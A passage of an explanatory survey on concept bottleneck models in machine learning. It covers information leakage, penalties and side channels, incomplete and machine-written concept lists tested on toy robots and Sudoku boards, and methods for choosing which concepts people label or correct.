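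Mahinpei and colleagues tried to fix this by adding an unlabelled number to the bottleneck, hoping it would represent the missing sign. It did so in only some training runs, and the two labelled scores still carried information about the sign. Removing correlations between the parts of a representation also failed, because two variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

### Restricting concepts to yes or no

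Rounding the score removes the hidden information in the coin example, because 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0. Bottlenecks that round their scores are called *hard*, and those that pass on graded scores are called *soft*. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compared the two on artificial datasets whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Soft bottlenecks still gave high accuracy, while hard ones reduced it to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

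Hard models are less accurate on real tasks. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), traced this to two causes, an incomplete concept list and a concept predictor that treats each concept separately. Such a predictor might give both "fur" and "scales" a fair probability for the same animal, although no animal in the data has both. A soft model can learn to interpret these scores, but a hard model can end up with an impossible combination. Havasi and colleagues therefore built an *autoregressive* predictor, which predicts the concepts one at a time, using the earlier predictions to make each new one.

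They tested it on the bird photographs with all 112 attributes. The first column of figures below gives the share of photographs for which a model got every attribute right.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft models' low concept scores are compatible with heavy leakage but do not establish it, so Havasi and colleagues go too far when they say that only leakage could let the models predict species so well with such poor concepts. A model that gets 97 percent of 112 attributes right still makes about three mistakes per photograph, and the other 109 attributes may well be enough to identify the species.

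Their correction test is better evidence. As a program replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the hard models improved, but the sequential and joint soft models got worse and still misidentified birds even with every true value. However, Koh and colleagues had found that corrections helped their joint bird model, and Espinosa Zarlenga later found that corrections improved several leaky models, including joint ones, when they had the full bird list. The experiments differed in training method and in which number stood for "yes", and Koh's team had already found that the choice of number matters. So leakage can make correct information harmful, but it doesn't always.

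For incomplete lists, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables, up to 100 of them for the birds. This moves the missing information into the open. People may not know what an unnamed variable means, but they can find out how much the model depends on it. A small extra network guesses the unnamed variables from the named concepts alone, so the model can also run without the side channel. Comparing its performance in the two modes yields an estimate of completeness:

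completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

This is the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain. For the coins it is 0.31/0.81, or about 0.38. For the birds it rose to 1 as the researchers added groups of attributes.

With the side channel, hard models trained on partial lists matched the accuracy of leaky soft ones and still responded well to correction, but they took longer to train. On a second task, computing a warning score for hospital patients from their vital signs, each pass through the data took 27 seconds for the plain hard model, 173 for the autoregressive one and 309 with the side channel added.

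### A penalty for extra information

Rounding changes the scores after the network has computed them, so it does not change the underlying representation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes the problem to the training objective. Concept supervision penalises a representation if the concept is hard to recover from it, but not for containing other information as well. In the extreme case, the numbers assigned to "bone spur present" could encode the entire x-ray and still get a perfect concept score.

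The paper's remedy is to add a third term to the loss, alongside those for the answer and the concepts. This term penalises I(Ĉ_i; X | C_i), the information about the input that remains in a concept's representation once the concept's value is known. In practice, each yes-or-no concept has two fixed targets, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and the penalty grows with the squared distance between the representation and the target for the true value. The model also adds random noise to the representation. In the coin example, the penalty would pull the representations of both cases with A = 0 toward −3, and the noise would hide any small gap left between them.

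One test used pictures of simple shapes in coloured rooms. The answer was the shape, and the concept list left out the floor and wall colours, which were related to the answer. The researchers measured how much the representation reduced uncertainty about these colours, beyond what the concepts already explained.

| Model | Uncertainty about left-out colours removed | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
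| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% |

Hard bottlenecks reached about 30 percent accuracy on this task, so the named concepts can support roughly that much. The weak penalty removed most of the measured leakage without reducing accuracy. The small amount that remained must have been enough to supply most of the answers, so a low leakage score does not guarantee that the leakage is unimportant.

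The penalty had less effect on photographs. With about half of the bird attributes left out, a strong penalty lowered the measured leakage from 3.8 to 2.4 percent and species accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 percent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, leakage fell only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent. The paper acknowledges that removing all the extra information remains hard for such varied data. The penalty's strength is also hard to set in practice, because users cannot measure leakage about factors that nobody has labelled. The paper suggests indirect measures, such as how closely the layout of the representations matches that of the concept labels.

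Models with a weak or medium penalty generally gained the most from corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. Ordinary bottlenecks sometimes made more errors when many of their concepts were corrected.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* treats the lost accuracy as acceptable because it shows the model depends less on information outside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks few people would use such a model, since most concept lists are incomplete, including those that language models write, and proposes letting the extra information through but keeping it where a correction will not erase it.

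Espinosa Zarlenga calls this *benign leakage*. Each concept's representation Ĉ_i has to divide into a part C̄_i that a correction overwrites and a remainder R_i that it leaves alone. With R for all the remainders together, two conditions must hold at least approximately:

- *Sufficiency:* I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything about the answer that the input could add to the named concepts.
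- *Localization:* I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), where −i means all concepts except the i-th. What a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part that a correction overwrites.

For the coins, the obvious design has one number for A and a separate number for B. A person can correct A, the second number still reveals B, and accuracy stays at 100 percent. This design satisfies sufficiency, with half a bit on each side, but it fails localization as written. A contributes half a bit about the answer once B is known, but only 0.31 bits on its own. The two sides of the localization formula can differ whenever a named concept and a missing one interact, as they do in "A or B", so the formula captures the idea of localization only roughly.

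Two existing designs keep extra information from interfering with corrections. A *hybrid* model adds unnamed numbers next to the concept scores, much like the unlabelled number Mahinpei and colleagues tried. A *concept embedding model* computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. Correcting the concept selects one of the two vectors, but because both come from the image, the selected vector can still carry other details of it. In the tests of the added penalty, embedding models sometimes retained more information about left-out factors than networks with no concepts.

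Even if the extra information is kept safe, the second stage may ignore the concept and use only that information. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on an incomplete list of bird attributes, correcting the concepts had little effect on large hybrid models, joint models with unbounded scores, or embedding models trained without practice corrections.

The remedy is a loss term that Espinosa Zarlenga computes with all concepts corrected. During training, the program overwrites every predicted concept with its true value, lets the second stage compute an answer from these values and the remainders, and penalises errors in that answer:

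L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

The notation C := c means that the true values replace the predicted ones. Independent training is the limiting case in which this term outweighs everything else. For one embedding model, adding the term lengthened training by about 10 percent.

A short argument connects the term to sufficiency. If the second stage is flexible enough, and corrections leave R alone, the lowest value that L_int can reach for a given R is

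H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so the loss can fall further only if I(Y; R | C) rises. This term is the information about Y that the remainders R add to the concepts C, and sufficiency requires it.

No such proof exists for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it emerges because networks tend to learn simple solutions. During these practice corrections, the true concept values are already available in known places, so it is simpler for the second stage to use them there than for the first stage to encode the same facts again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept penalty and overwrote 22 of its internal numbers with true attribute values during training. The network became responsive to corrections, and when the 22 numbers were not overwritten, they predicted their attributes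 with an average AUROC of 80.8 percent.

### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment used the 22 concepts in seven randomly chosen groups of bird attributes, out of 28 groups in total. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independent bottleneck, as an example of a model with very little leakage, with a hybrid that had 500 unnamed numbers and was trained with the new loss term.

| | Hybrid with L_int | Independent bottleneck |
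|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUROC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid was far more accurate and predicted the concepts almost equally well. It also gained more from corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the two models used the concepts in the same way. In both, the second stage gives each input a weight for each species, so one can compare the five inputs with the largest weights. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's top five were also in the independent model's top five, even though the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.45. A hybrid trained without the new loss term shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

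These results are good evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins correction. Similar patterns appeared on four more datasets for models whose corrections leave the extra information intact. When corrections erase that information, the effect in the coin example also occurred on real data. With nine of 85 animal attributes as concepts, joint models trained with L_int started out more accurate than independent ones, then lost accuracy as concepts were corrected.

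The evidence that the hybrid is as interpretable as the independent model is much weaker. Concept AUROC measures the accuracy of the concept scores, so it would be the same whatever the 500 unnamed numbers contained. The overlap in weights covers only the five largest for each species. Hundreds of smaller weights can together have more effect than those five, and because the unnamed numbers have no fixed range, a small weight on a large number can matter more than a large weight on a concept score. The hybrid's advantage of almost 26 percentage points implies that inputs outside the shared top five decide many cases. Espinosa Zarlenga presents both measures as proxies and uses them because earlier papers did. That is a fair reply to those papers, but it doesn't show how the hybrid reaches its answers.

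For alignment, the larger omission is shortcut learning. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it a legitimate concern that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but leaves it aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. Makonnen and colleagues class leakage itself as a form of shortcut learning. One reason to force decisions through named concepts was to prevent shortcuts, but sufficiency allows them again. If each species has its own background in the training photographs, the background provides information about the species that an incomplete list of attributes lacks. A model can then satisfy sufficiency in full only by keeping that information, and L_int rewards it for doing so.

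The experiments hint at this problem. On a dataset of scenes with about 20 examples per category, Espinosa Zarlenga had to switch off a random 75 percent of the unnamed numbers at each training step to keep the models from memorising individual images through them. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that leakage can severely impair correction when the data change. The experiments did not test the 22-concept hybrid on birds with shuffled backgrounds, so nobody knows how much of its 26-point advantage would remain there.

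## Toy robots and Sudoku boards: incomplete and machine-written concept sets

With photographs of birds or x-rays of knees, nobody can be certain which concepts a list leaves out, or whether an error comes from the list or from the model. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this problem by generating data from rules they wrote themselves. They can remove a concept, mislabel it or make it hard to see, and then trace the errors that follow.

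### The robots and their rule

The first task is to sort small pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. A robot's type depends on a score:

score = 6n + 8 (if its feet are pointy) − 3 (if it has knees) − 2 (if it has elbows) − 16.5

Here n is the number of these five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. The robot is a Glorp with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with elbows, flat feet, no knees and three of the five features scores −0.5, which gives it an 11 percent chance of being a Glorp. If its feet were pointy instead, it would score 7.5 and almost certainly be a Glorp.

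Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on five concept sets:

- The *true* set has seven concepts from the rule, including whether the feet are pointy.
- The *discovered* set has what annotators would list after looking at the training pictures. Feet come in ten varieties, five flat and five pointy, but the training pictures contain only six of them. The list therefore has a separate concept for each of those six and none for "pointy".
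- The *CLIP-labelled* set has the same concepts as the discovered set, but the labels come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image.
- The *language-model* set has twelve concepts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.
- The *CLIP-word* set has twelve single words that CLIP ranked.

They also compared three ways of correcting concepts. The first always gives the true value, and the second is a simulated expert that is right 80 percent of the time on each concept. The third is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which receives a sharper picture of the robot than the CBM does.

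The table gives the percentage of test robots that each model classified correctly. The model is a label-free CBM (explained below) for the last three concept sets and a standard CBM for the others. An ordinary network, trained to predict a robot's type directly from its picture, classified 88 percent correctly.

| Concept set | No correction | Perfect corrector | 80% expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
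| True | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Discovered | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| CLIP-labelled | 71.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Language-model | 72.7 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 |
| CLIP-word | 74.2 | 68.4 | 58.7 | 49.9 |

The last three columns are for a budget that allows every concept to be corrected. Even then, the program corrected a robot's concepts only when new values seemed reasonably likely to change the answer.

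### The foot shape nobody listed

With the true concepts, the CBM started out less accurate than the ordinary network and overtook it after correction. Correcting one concept per robot was enough to reach 91.8 percent accuracy. Even the true set leaves out elbows, so under the published rule, predictions based only on its seven concepts can be right at most about 93 percent of the time.

Much of the improvement came from correcting the knee concept. The pictures were only 32 pixels across, and the CBM's knee detector did no better than chance. A model given everything except knees and elbows could reach at most about 91 percent, so the perfect corrector supplied a fact that the networks could hardly get from the picture. This advantage is realistic if the person has a better view than the model, but it means that the corrected CBM had information the ordinary network lacked.

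With the discovered concepts, the CBM stayed about two points below the ordinary network even when the budget covered every concept. The test pictures contained all ten kinds of foot in equal numbers, so 40 percent of the robots had a kind that was not on the list. All six foot concepts were correctly "no" for these robots, so a person who saw that a robot had pointy feet could not tell the model by correcting a concept.

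After correction, the CBM classified 77 percent of the robots with unlisted feet correctly, and 92 percent of the rest. With the true concepts, it got 91 and 93 percent right. The rule implies that someone who knew everything on the discovered list, but not whether the feet were pointy, could get at best about 77 percent right. The CBM was therefore using its concepts about as well as it could, and its lower accuracy on robots with unlisted feet came from the incomplete list.

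Annotators could not have found this fault by checking the list against the training data, because every robot there had one of the six listed kinds of foot. The size of the shortfall depends on how common the unlisted kinds are, and Skirzyński and colleagues chose the 40 percent themselves, so the two-point figure is not an estimate of how much a missing concept would matter in medicine or elsewhere.

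### Three designs that could have recovered it

Some concept models pass on more information from the image than the values of the listed concepts, so they could in principle learn about pointy feet without a label. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three such models. For different reasons, none outperformed the ordinary network on the discovered set, even with perfect corrections.

The concept embedding model came closest, at about 88 percent. Its vectors for the foot concepts did contain the missing fact, since a probe trained on robots with unlisted feet could tell pointy from flat at least 99 percent of the time. But a probe trained on the familiar feet was between 30 and 90 percent accurate on the unlisted ones over four training runs. The model had encoded "pointy" differently for the two groups, and its second stage had learned to use only the encoding for familiar feet. In the run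 where the probe transferred best, the model classified 83 percent of robots with unlisted feet correctly before correction, compared with 71 to 74 percent in the other three.

The accuracy of *ProbCBM*, which represents each concept as a range of possible vectors, fell from 86.1 to 83.3 percent with up to three corrections per robot. A correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a fixed one for "present" or "absent", and training fits these fixed vectors to the model's own concept detector. Since the detector could not recognise knees, the vectors for "knees" and "no knees" came out nearly identical. Correcting the concept therefore removed information from the image and added almost none.

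This weakness is more serious when the important cases are rare. Under a second rule, 87.5 percent of robots were Glorps. ProbCBM classified every robot as a Glorp, which made it 87.5 percent accurate, and correcting one concept per robot did not improve this. The standard CBM was 83.9 percent accurate without correction, but one perfect correction per robot raised that to 95.2 percent. Someone who chose the model with the higher uncorrected accuracy would have picked ProbCBM, which gave an expert almost no way to catch a Drent.

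In the energy-based model, by contrast, learning the concepts damaged the representation. The model uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and, until someone makes a correction, to predict the type directly. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept terms in the loss, it became about 8 points more accurate, and it also improved on robots with familiar feet. Supplying concepts can therefore make a representation less useful for the task, at least when the list is poorly chosen and the network is small.

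### Two correctors with the same average accuracy

The simulated expert and the language model each answered about 80 percent of the concept questions correctly. But on the true and discovered concept sets, the expert's corrections achieved 42 percent of the gain from perfect correction, while the language model's achieved only 11 percent.

The difference came from knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The language model was right about knees half the time, no better than chance, but offset those errors with more accurate answers on concepts that the CBM could already detect. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the correctors' results also switched. With the true concepts and one correction per robot, the language model's result rose from 83.9 to 88.5 percent and the expert's fell from 88.6 to 84.0 percent.

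A corrector's value therefore depends on whether it is right where the model is wrong, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that. The simulated expert may be more useful than a real person would be, because its mistakes are spread evenly over the concepts, whereas people would probably also struggle with parts that are hard to see. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might recognise the knees, but the same problem would arise wherever a corrector and a model both tend to get the same concept wrong.

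With the true concepts, letting the expert correct one concept per robot raised accuracy to 88.6 percent, but letting the expert correct all of them raised it only to 86.0 percent. An expert who is wrong one time in five will overwrite some values that the model got right.

Knees also caused a problem in a test of *alignment constraints*, limits that people place on a model's second stage to make it agree with their knowledge of the subject. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on knees to be zero or higher. A sensible engineer might do this, since both types of robot can have knees and the detector cannot pick them up. But in the true rule, having knees counts against being a Glorp, so the constraint forced the weight to zero and knees had no effect on the model's predictions.

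The engineer would have accepted the change after an ordinary accuracy check. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0 to 91.5 percent, and accuracy on test robots before correction rose because the model no longer relied on a detector that performed roughly at chance. But the change disconnected the concept on which human help mattered most, so correcting every concept then improved accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint.

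### When machines write or label the concepts

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so researchers have used other models to do it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model lists features that should help to recognise each class. CLIP, or a similar model, then scores every training image against each feature. In a *label-free CBM*, a network learns to reproduce these scores, and a simple final layer uses them to predict the class.

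Skirzyński and colleagues used this design for the three automated concept sets. Correction lowered accuracy on all three, even when the corrector was perfect. In the most extreme case, one language model wrote the concepts and another corrected them, and accuracy fell from 72.7 to 41.1 percent, below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing.

To find the cause, the researchers "corrected" each model with its own answers. If a label-free CBM gives a concept a score that counts as "yes", the program replaces it with a standard high score that also means "yes". The concept's value stays the same, and only the exact score is lost. The table shows how this changed accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that the program corrected.

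| Concept set | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-labelled | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Language-model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| CLIP-word | −5.2 | −5.2 |

Nearly all the harm came from losing the exact scores. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models relied on leakage. The control supports this, though it doesn't show what the extra information was. Some of it could have been uncertainty about the concept, which is also lost when a probable "yes" becomes a certain one. Either way, a person who corrected these models would usually have made them worse.

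Losing the exact scores also hurt the three more elaborate designs when they used the true or discovered concepts. But in those cases, true values always did better than the model's own answers, and this gain usually outweighed the loss.

The same pattern appeared in two smaller tests on real images. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, correcting all of the clinicians' concepts raised a CBM's accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 percent. A label-free CBM started at 69.7 percent, fell to 60.0 with up to two corrections, and ended at 68.8 with all of them. On photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 84.8 to 44.5 percent and raised that of the CBM with human labels from 39.6 to 70.6 percent. The bird figures come from a single training run, and the human labels were the noisy ones for individual photographs.

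### How good are the machine labels?

Debole and colleagues compared machine labels directly with human ones. The concepts that language models list can be odd. Those published for recognising birds included "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a loud, harsh cry", which a photograph cannot show. CLIP still gives every photograph a score for such a phrase, and the final layer can use that score. The lists are also long, with 370 to over 2,000 concepts, compared with 112 in the human list. Mahinpei and colleagues found with their random boundaries that enough arbitrary concepts can carry a lot of information about an image.

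To test the labels separately from the lists, Debole and colleagues gave every method the human list. They measured precision, roughly the share of the machine's labels that were right, and recall, the share of the correct labels that it found. On birds, the object detector Grounding DINO had a precision of 97 percent and a recall of 90 percent. On celebrity faces, the best labeller, a chat model called LLaVA, had a precision of 69 percent and a recall of 67 percent. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, which would be easy for a person to label, no labeller had a precision above 32 percent. The researchers suspect that these pictures were too unlike the labellers' training data.

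The prompt for LLaVA was flawed because it began by naming the image's class, which could distort both the labels and the models trained on them. A model that is given a bird's species can answer questions about its beak from general knowledge instead of from the image. For the faces, the class was the person's gender, which was also what the CBM had to predict. The CBM trained on those labels scored 0.99 out of 1 on the researchers' measure of leakage, the highest of any model they tested. One likely reason is that the labels already contained information about gender.

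Models often answered well even when they predicted the concepts poorly. A follow-up paper, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), reports that a label-free CBM scored 0.96 out of 1 on the shapes task, but its average concept AUROC was only 0.72. A CBM trained entirely on human labels scored 0.99 on both.

The follow-up also offers a remedy that takes less work than labelling every image by hand. People label about 340 images, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model, estimates the concepts in other images from labelled ones with similar CLIP representations. This raised the concept AUROC from 0.72 to 0.95 on the shapes, with fewer than 1 percent of the training images labelled, and from 0.56 to 0.88 on skin lesions. CLIP evidently represented these concepts better than its direct labels suggested. The experiments focused on the accuracy of the concepts and answers,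 so it remains unclear whether correcting these concepts would help more than correcting those of a label-free CBM.

Machine-written concepts can also help when they add to a list instead of replacing it. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Adding concepts from a language model to an incomplete list raised accuracy from 69 to 79 percent. Correcting the original concepts then raised it to 85 percent, while correcting the language model's concepts instead raised it to 94 percent. Correction therefore doesn't always fail on machine-written concepts. Such a large gain could also mean that the true values of the added concepts nearly amount to the diagnosis itself.

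In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) abandon fixed concept lists, arguing that lists based on class names miss features that matter in a particular dataset. Their system has a vision-language model write several captions for each image, removes any class names, and trains a text classifier on what is left. The classifier never receives the image, and its training cannot alter the captions, which the researchers say rules out leakage by design. But the classifier could still pick up on word choices that a reader would overlook. People also no longer decide in advance which variables the system should use, which was the purpose of supplying concepts.

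### Checking Sudoku boards

In the second task of Skirzyński and colleagues, a model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. A valid board has each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three block. This gives 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and the board is valid only if all 27 hold:

valid = c₁ AND c₂ AND … AND c₂₇

The boards are images with printed and handwritten digits. A separate network reads the digits, and the models work from its readings. A model can decline to answer and leave a board to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues set each model's threshold for answering so that the model would be right on 99 percent of the boards it answered.

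With clear images, the standard CBM answered 79.8 percent of boards without help, and the ordinary network answered 2.6 percent. The researchers suggest that the CBM had an easier task because it could learn to check each constraint separately and then to combine the results. The ordinary network had to learn the whole rule from 600 "valid" or "invalid" labels, one for each training board. The CBM also had 16,200 labels for individual constraints.

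The CBM had another advantage besides the labels. Its network grouped the cells into rows, columns and blocks before checking them, so the engineers had built part of the game's structure into it. The ordinary network used general-purpose image layers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the grouping, and an ordinary network with the same grouping might have done much better.

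The 99 percent target is also very demanding for such a small experiment. The researchers set the thresholds on 200 boards, so a model that answered 160 of them could make at most one mistake and still meet the target. With a 95 percent target, the CBM answered 94.8 percent of boards.

The AND rule helps because it divides a hard problem into 27 easier ones, but a single constraint wrongly judged as violated makes a valid board look invalid. With clear images, the CBM judged 97.5 percent of constraints correctly, yet a quarter of boards had at least one wrong. With blurry images, its accuracy on constraints fell to 92.3 percent, the share of boards with an error rose to 59 percent, and the CBM answered only 58.8 percent of boards without help.

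People could help by checking constraints on the boards that the model had declined. Skirzyński and colleagues measured the benefit as the share of boards answered minus the average share of constraints people checked. Checking three of a board's 27 constraints, for example, offsets a ninth of the gain from answering one board. With clear images, this measure rose from 79.8 to 81.9 percent when people checked up to three constraints per declined board, then fell to 74.5 percent when they could check them all. With blurry images, the measure was highest with a limit of eight constraints per declined board.

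Even with the true values of all 27 concepts, the CBM's predictions remained uncertain for 42 percent of the boards it had declined to classify. Its second stage had to learn the AND rule from examples and did so imperfectly. It gave boards with two violated constraints an 89 percent chance of being valid, although a single violation makes a board invalid.

When people know the rule, they can supply it along with the concepts. In another test, Skirzyński and colleagues gave models the digits directly and reversed some of the "valid" and "invalid" labels in training. With 30 percent of labels reversed, the ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy and a CBM that learned the rule lost about five. A CBM with a hard-coded AND rule lost none, since it never used those labels.

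Skirzyński and colleagues expect their Sudoku results to carry over to document checking, where a form is acceptable only if many separate conditions hold. They also compare CBMs to software in which a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. They warn that their absolute figures may be too optimistic for real tasks. A Sudoku board has exactly 27 agreed constraints, but people writing the questions used to check an agent may miss one, as the annotators missed the robots' feet.

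## Deciding which concepts people should label or correct

Human effort on concepts is limited in three ways. Before training, people choose a list of concepts and label examples of each, and the number of labels they can provide is the *labelling budget*. Once the model is in use, a person may check some of its concept values for each new case, within a *checking budget*. A person's *capacity* is the number of concepts they can judge before mistakes become common. A change that eases one limit may not ease another. The Sudoku bottleneck of Skirzyński and colleagues, for example, needed thousands of constraint labels for training, but people helped it most by checking only a few constraints per declined board.

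### Choosing a short list

One way to spend a small labelling budget is *greedy selection*, which builds the list one concept at a time. At each step, engineers add the concept that reveals most about the answer, given the concepts they have already chosen. If S is the current list and Y the answer, they add the concept C with the largest value of

I(Y; C | S)

Suppose a model has to recognise four equally common animals:

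| Animal | Feathers | Beak | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | yes | yes | yes |
| Duck | yes | yes | yes |
| Bat | no | no | yes |
| Squirrel | no | no | no |

Identifying the animal takes two bits of information. "Feathers" and "beak" supply one bit each, and "wings" supplies 0.81. An engineer who scored each concept separately and could use only two would choose "feathers" and "beak". But every animal has either both or neither, so "beak" adds no information to "feathers", and the model would be right only half the time.

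Greedy selection also starts with feathers (or the beak, which scores the same). It then scores the beak at zero bits and wings at half a bit, because wings separate the bat from the squirrel. With feathers and wings on the list, the model has to guess only between the owl and the duck, and its accuracy rises to 75 percent.

The method can miss concepts that are informative only in combination. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, neither is informative alone, and greedy selection may never add either. The method also needs a sample of cases with every candidate concept labelled in order to estimate the scores. The scores depend entirely on that sample, so in the altered bird photographs of Koh and colleagues, "kind of background" would have ranked first.

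An informative concept is of little use if the model cannot learn to detect it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared how well simple classifiers could learn concepts with how well existing models had learned the final answers. The median precision score, adjusted for how common each item is, was 2.3 percent for bird attributes and 65.9 percent for bird species. For photographs of places, it was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for the type of place. The researchers advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the answer.

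The comparison is uneven because the concept classifiers used features from a network already trained for general image recognition. Training a whole network on the concepts might narrow the gap. The advice also doesn't account for what people can contribute later. The models of Skirzyński and colleagues could barely detect the robots' knees, yet "has knees" was the most valuable concept on the list once someone with a better view could correct it.

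### Labelling a few moments of a game

The labelling problem is much larger in reinforcement learning, where a program, called an agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards. An agent may pass through millions of situations, or *states*, during training, and earlier concept-based methods needed labels for all of them. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of labels needed to a few hundred or a few thousand. Its agents have a bottleneck, in which one half of the network predicts concepts from the screen and the other half uses those predictions to choose an action.

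For the Atari game Pong, the method works as follows:

1. The agent plays with its current skills. The program keeps about one state in ten, since consecutive screens are nearly identical, until it has 4,000 candidates.
2. Five separately trained concept predictors examine the candidates. The program requests labels for the 200 states on which they disagree most, retrains the predictors, and repeats this until it has 1,000 new labelled states.
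3. The agent's concept half trains on all the labels so far. The program then freezes it and trains the action half by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. The improved agent plays again and reaches situations that the weaker one never saw. The whole cycle runs five times, for a total of 5,000 labelled states.

For concepts with separate categories, disagreement is one minus the share of predictors that gave the most common answer. If three of the five predictors agree on the ball's position, the score is 0.4.

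The table compares this with labelling the same number of states chosen at random during training. It reports reward as a percentage of what an agent achieved when given the true concept values.

| Game | Labelled states | Reward, random choice | Reward, LICORICE | Concept error, LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 34% | 100% | 0.02 (squared error) |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 300 | 89% | 99% | 5% |
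| Avoiding moving obstacles | 300 | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 96% | 100% | 5% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 94% | 100% | 24% |

An earlier method with unlimited labels used between 1 and 15 million of them and earned about the same rewards, but its concept error in Pong was close to zero. With only 1,000 labelled states, the LICORICE agent earned 99 percent of the reward in Pong even though it got 65 percent of its concept values wrong.

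Part of the explanation is that Ye and colleagues counted a Pong prediction as correct only if it matched exactly, and most of the concepts have well over a hundred possible values. A ball position that is off by one pixel is good enough to play with. But the action half also learns from the predictor's output, including its mistakes, so it can play well on values that are wrong in a consistent way. A high reward is therefore weak evidence that a person could trust the concept values to show what the agent is responding to.

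Ye and colleagues tested correction by corrupting the agent's concept predictions with random errors and then replacing concept values with the true ones. Reward rose as they replaced the values. The test shows that the half of the model that chooses actions responds to its concepts, but it provides much less evidence about whether correcting the agent's own mistakes would help.

Labelling also takes more work than the label counts suggest, because each labelled state in Pong needs values for seven concepts. Labelling 5,000 states therefore requires 35,000 values, which would take nearly ten hours at one second each. The values came from the games' code or memory rather than from people, and some would be very hard to judge by eye. For example, one Pong concept is the paddle's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, which has 704 possible values.

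When GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, supplied the labels instead, the agents earned 83 percent of the reward in the door game and 88 percent in the obstacle game, but less than 25 percent in the other three. GPT-4o mislabelled about 30 percent of the values in the door game and nearly 90 percent in Pong. Choosing states well cannot make up for labels that are mostly wrong, though current models would probably label more accurately.

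### Choosing what to check

Once a model is in use, people need a way to choose which of its concept values to check first. Correcting two of the ten concepts substantially reduced the error of Koh and colleagues' x-ray model, but for their bird model they chose which groups of attributes to correct at random. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compared random choice with several better-informed rules.

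The simplest is to check the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, where the model is most uncertain. The drawback is that an uncertain concept may not matter. Another rule estimates how much a correction would change the answer. If p is the predicted probability that a concept is present, its score is

(1 − p) × D(answer if absent, current answer) + p × D(answer if present, current answer)

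D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "long tail" and 0.8 to "has scales", and tail length has no effect on its answer. Its probability for "reptile" is currently 0.74, and would rise to 0.9 if a person confirmed the scales or fall to 0.1 if they ruled them out. Choosing by uncertainty alone would select the tail for labeling, but this rule selects the scales, because the expected divergence is about 0.25 for the scales and zero for the tail.

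Calculating the expected change means running the model's second half twice for every concept, but this takes almost no time. On the bird data, each run took about 0.03 milliseconds, while a person needed about 0.7 seconds to label an attribute.

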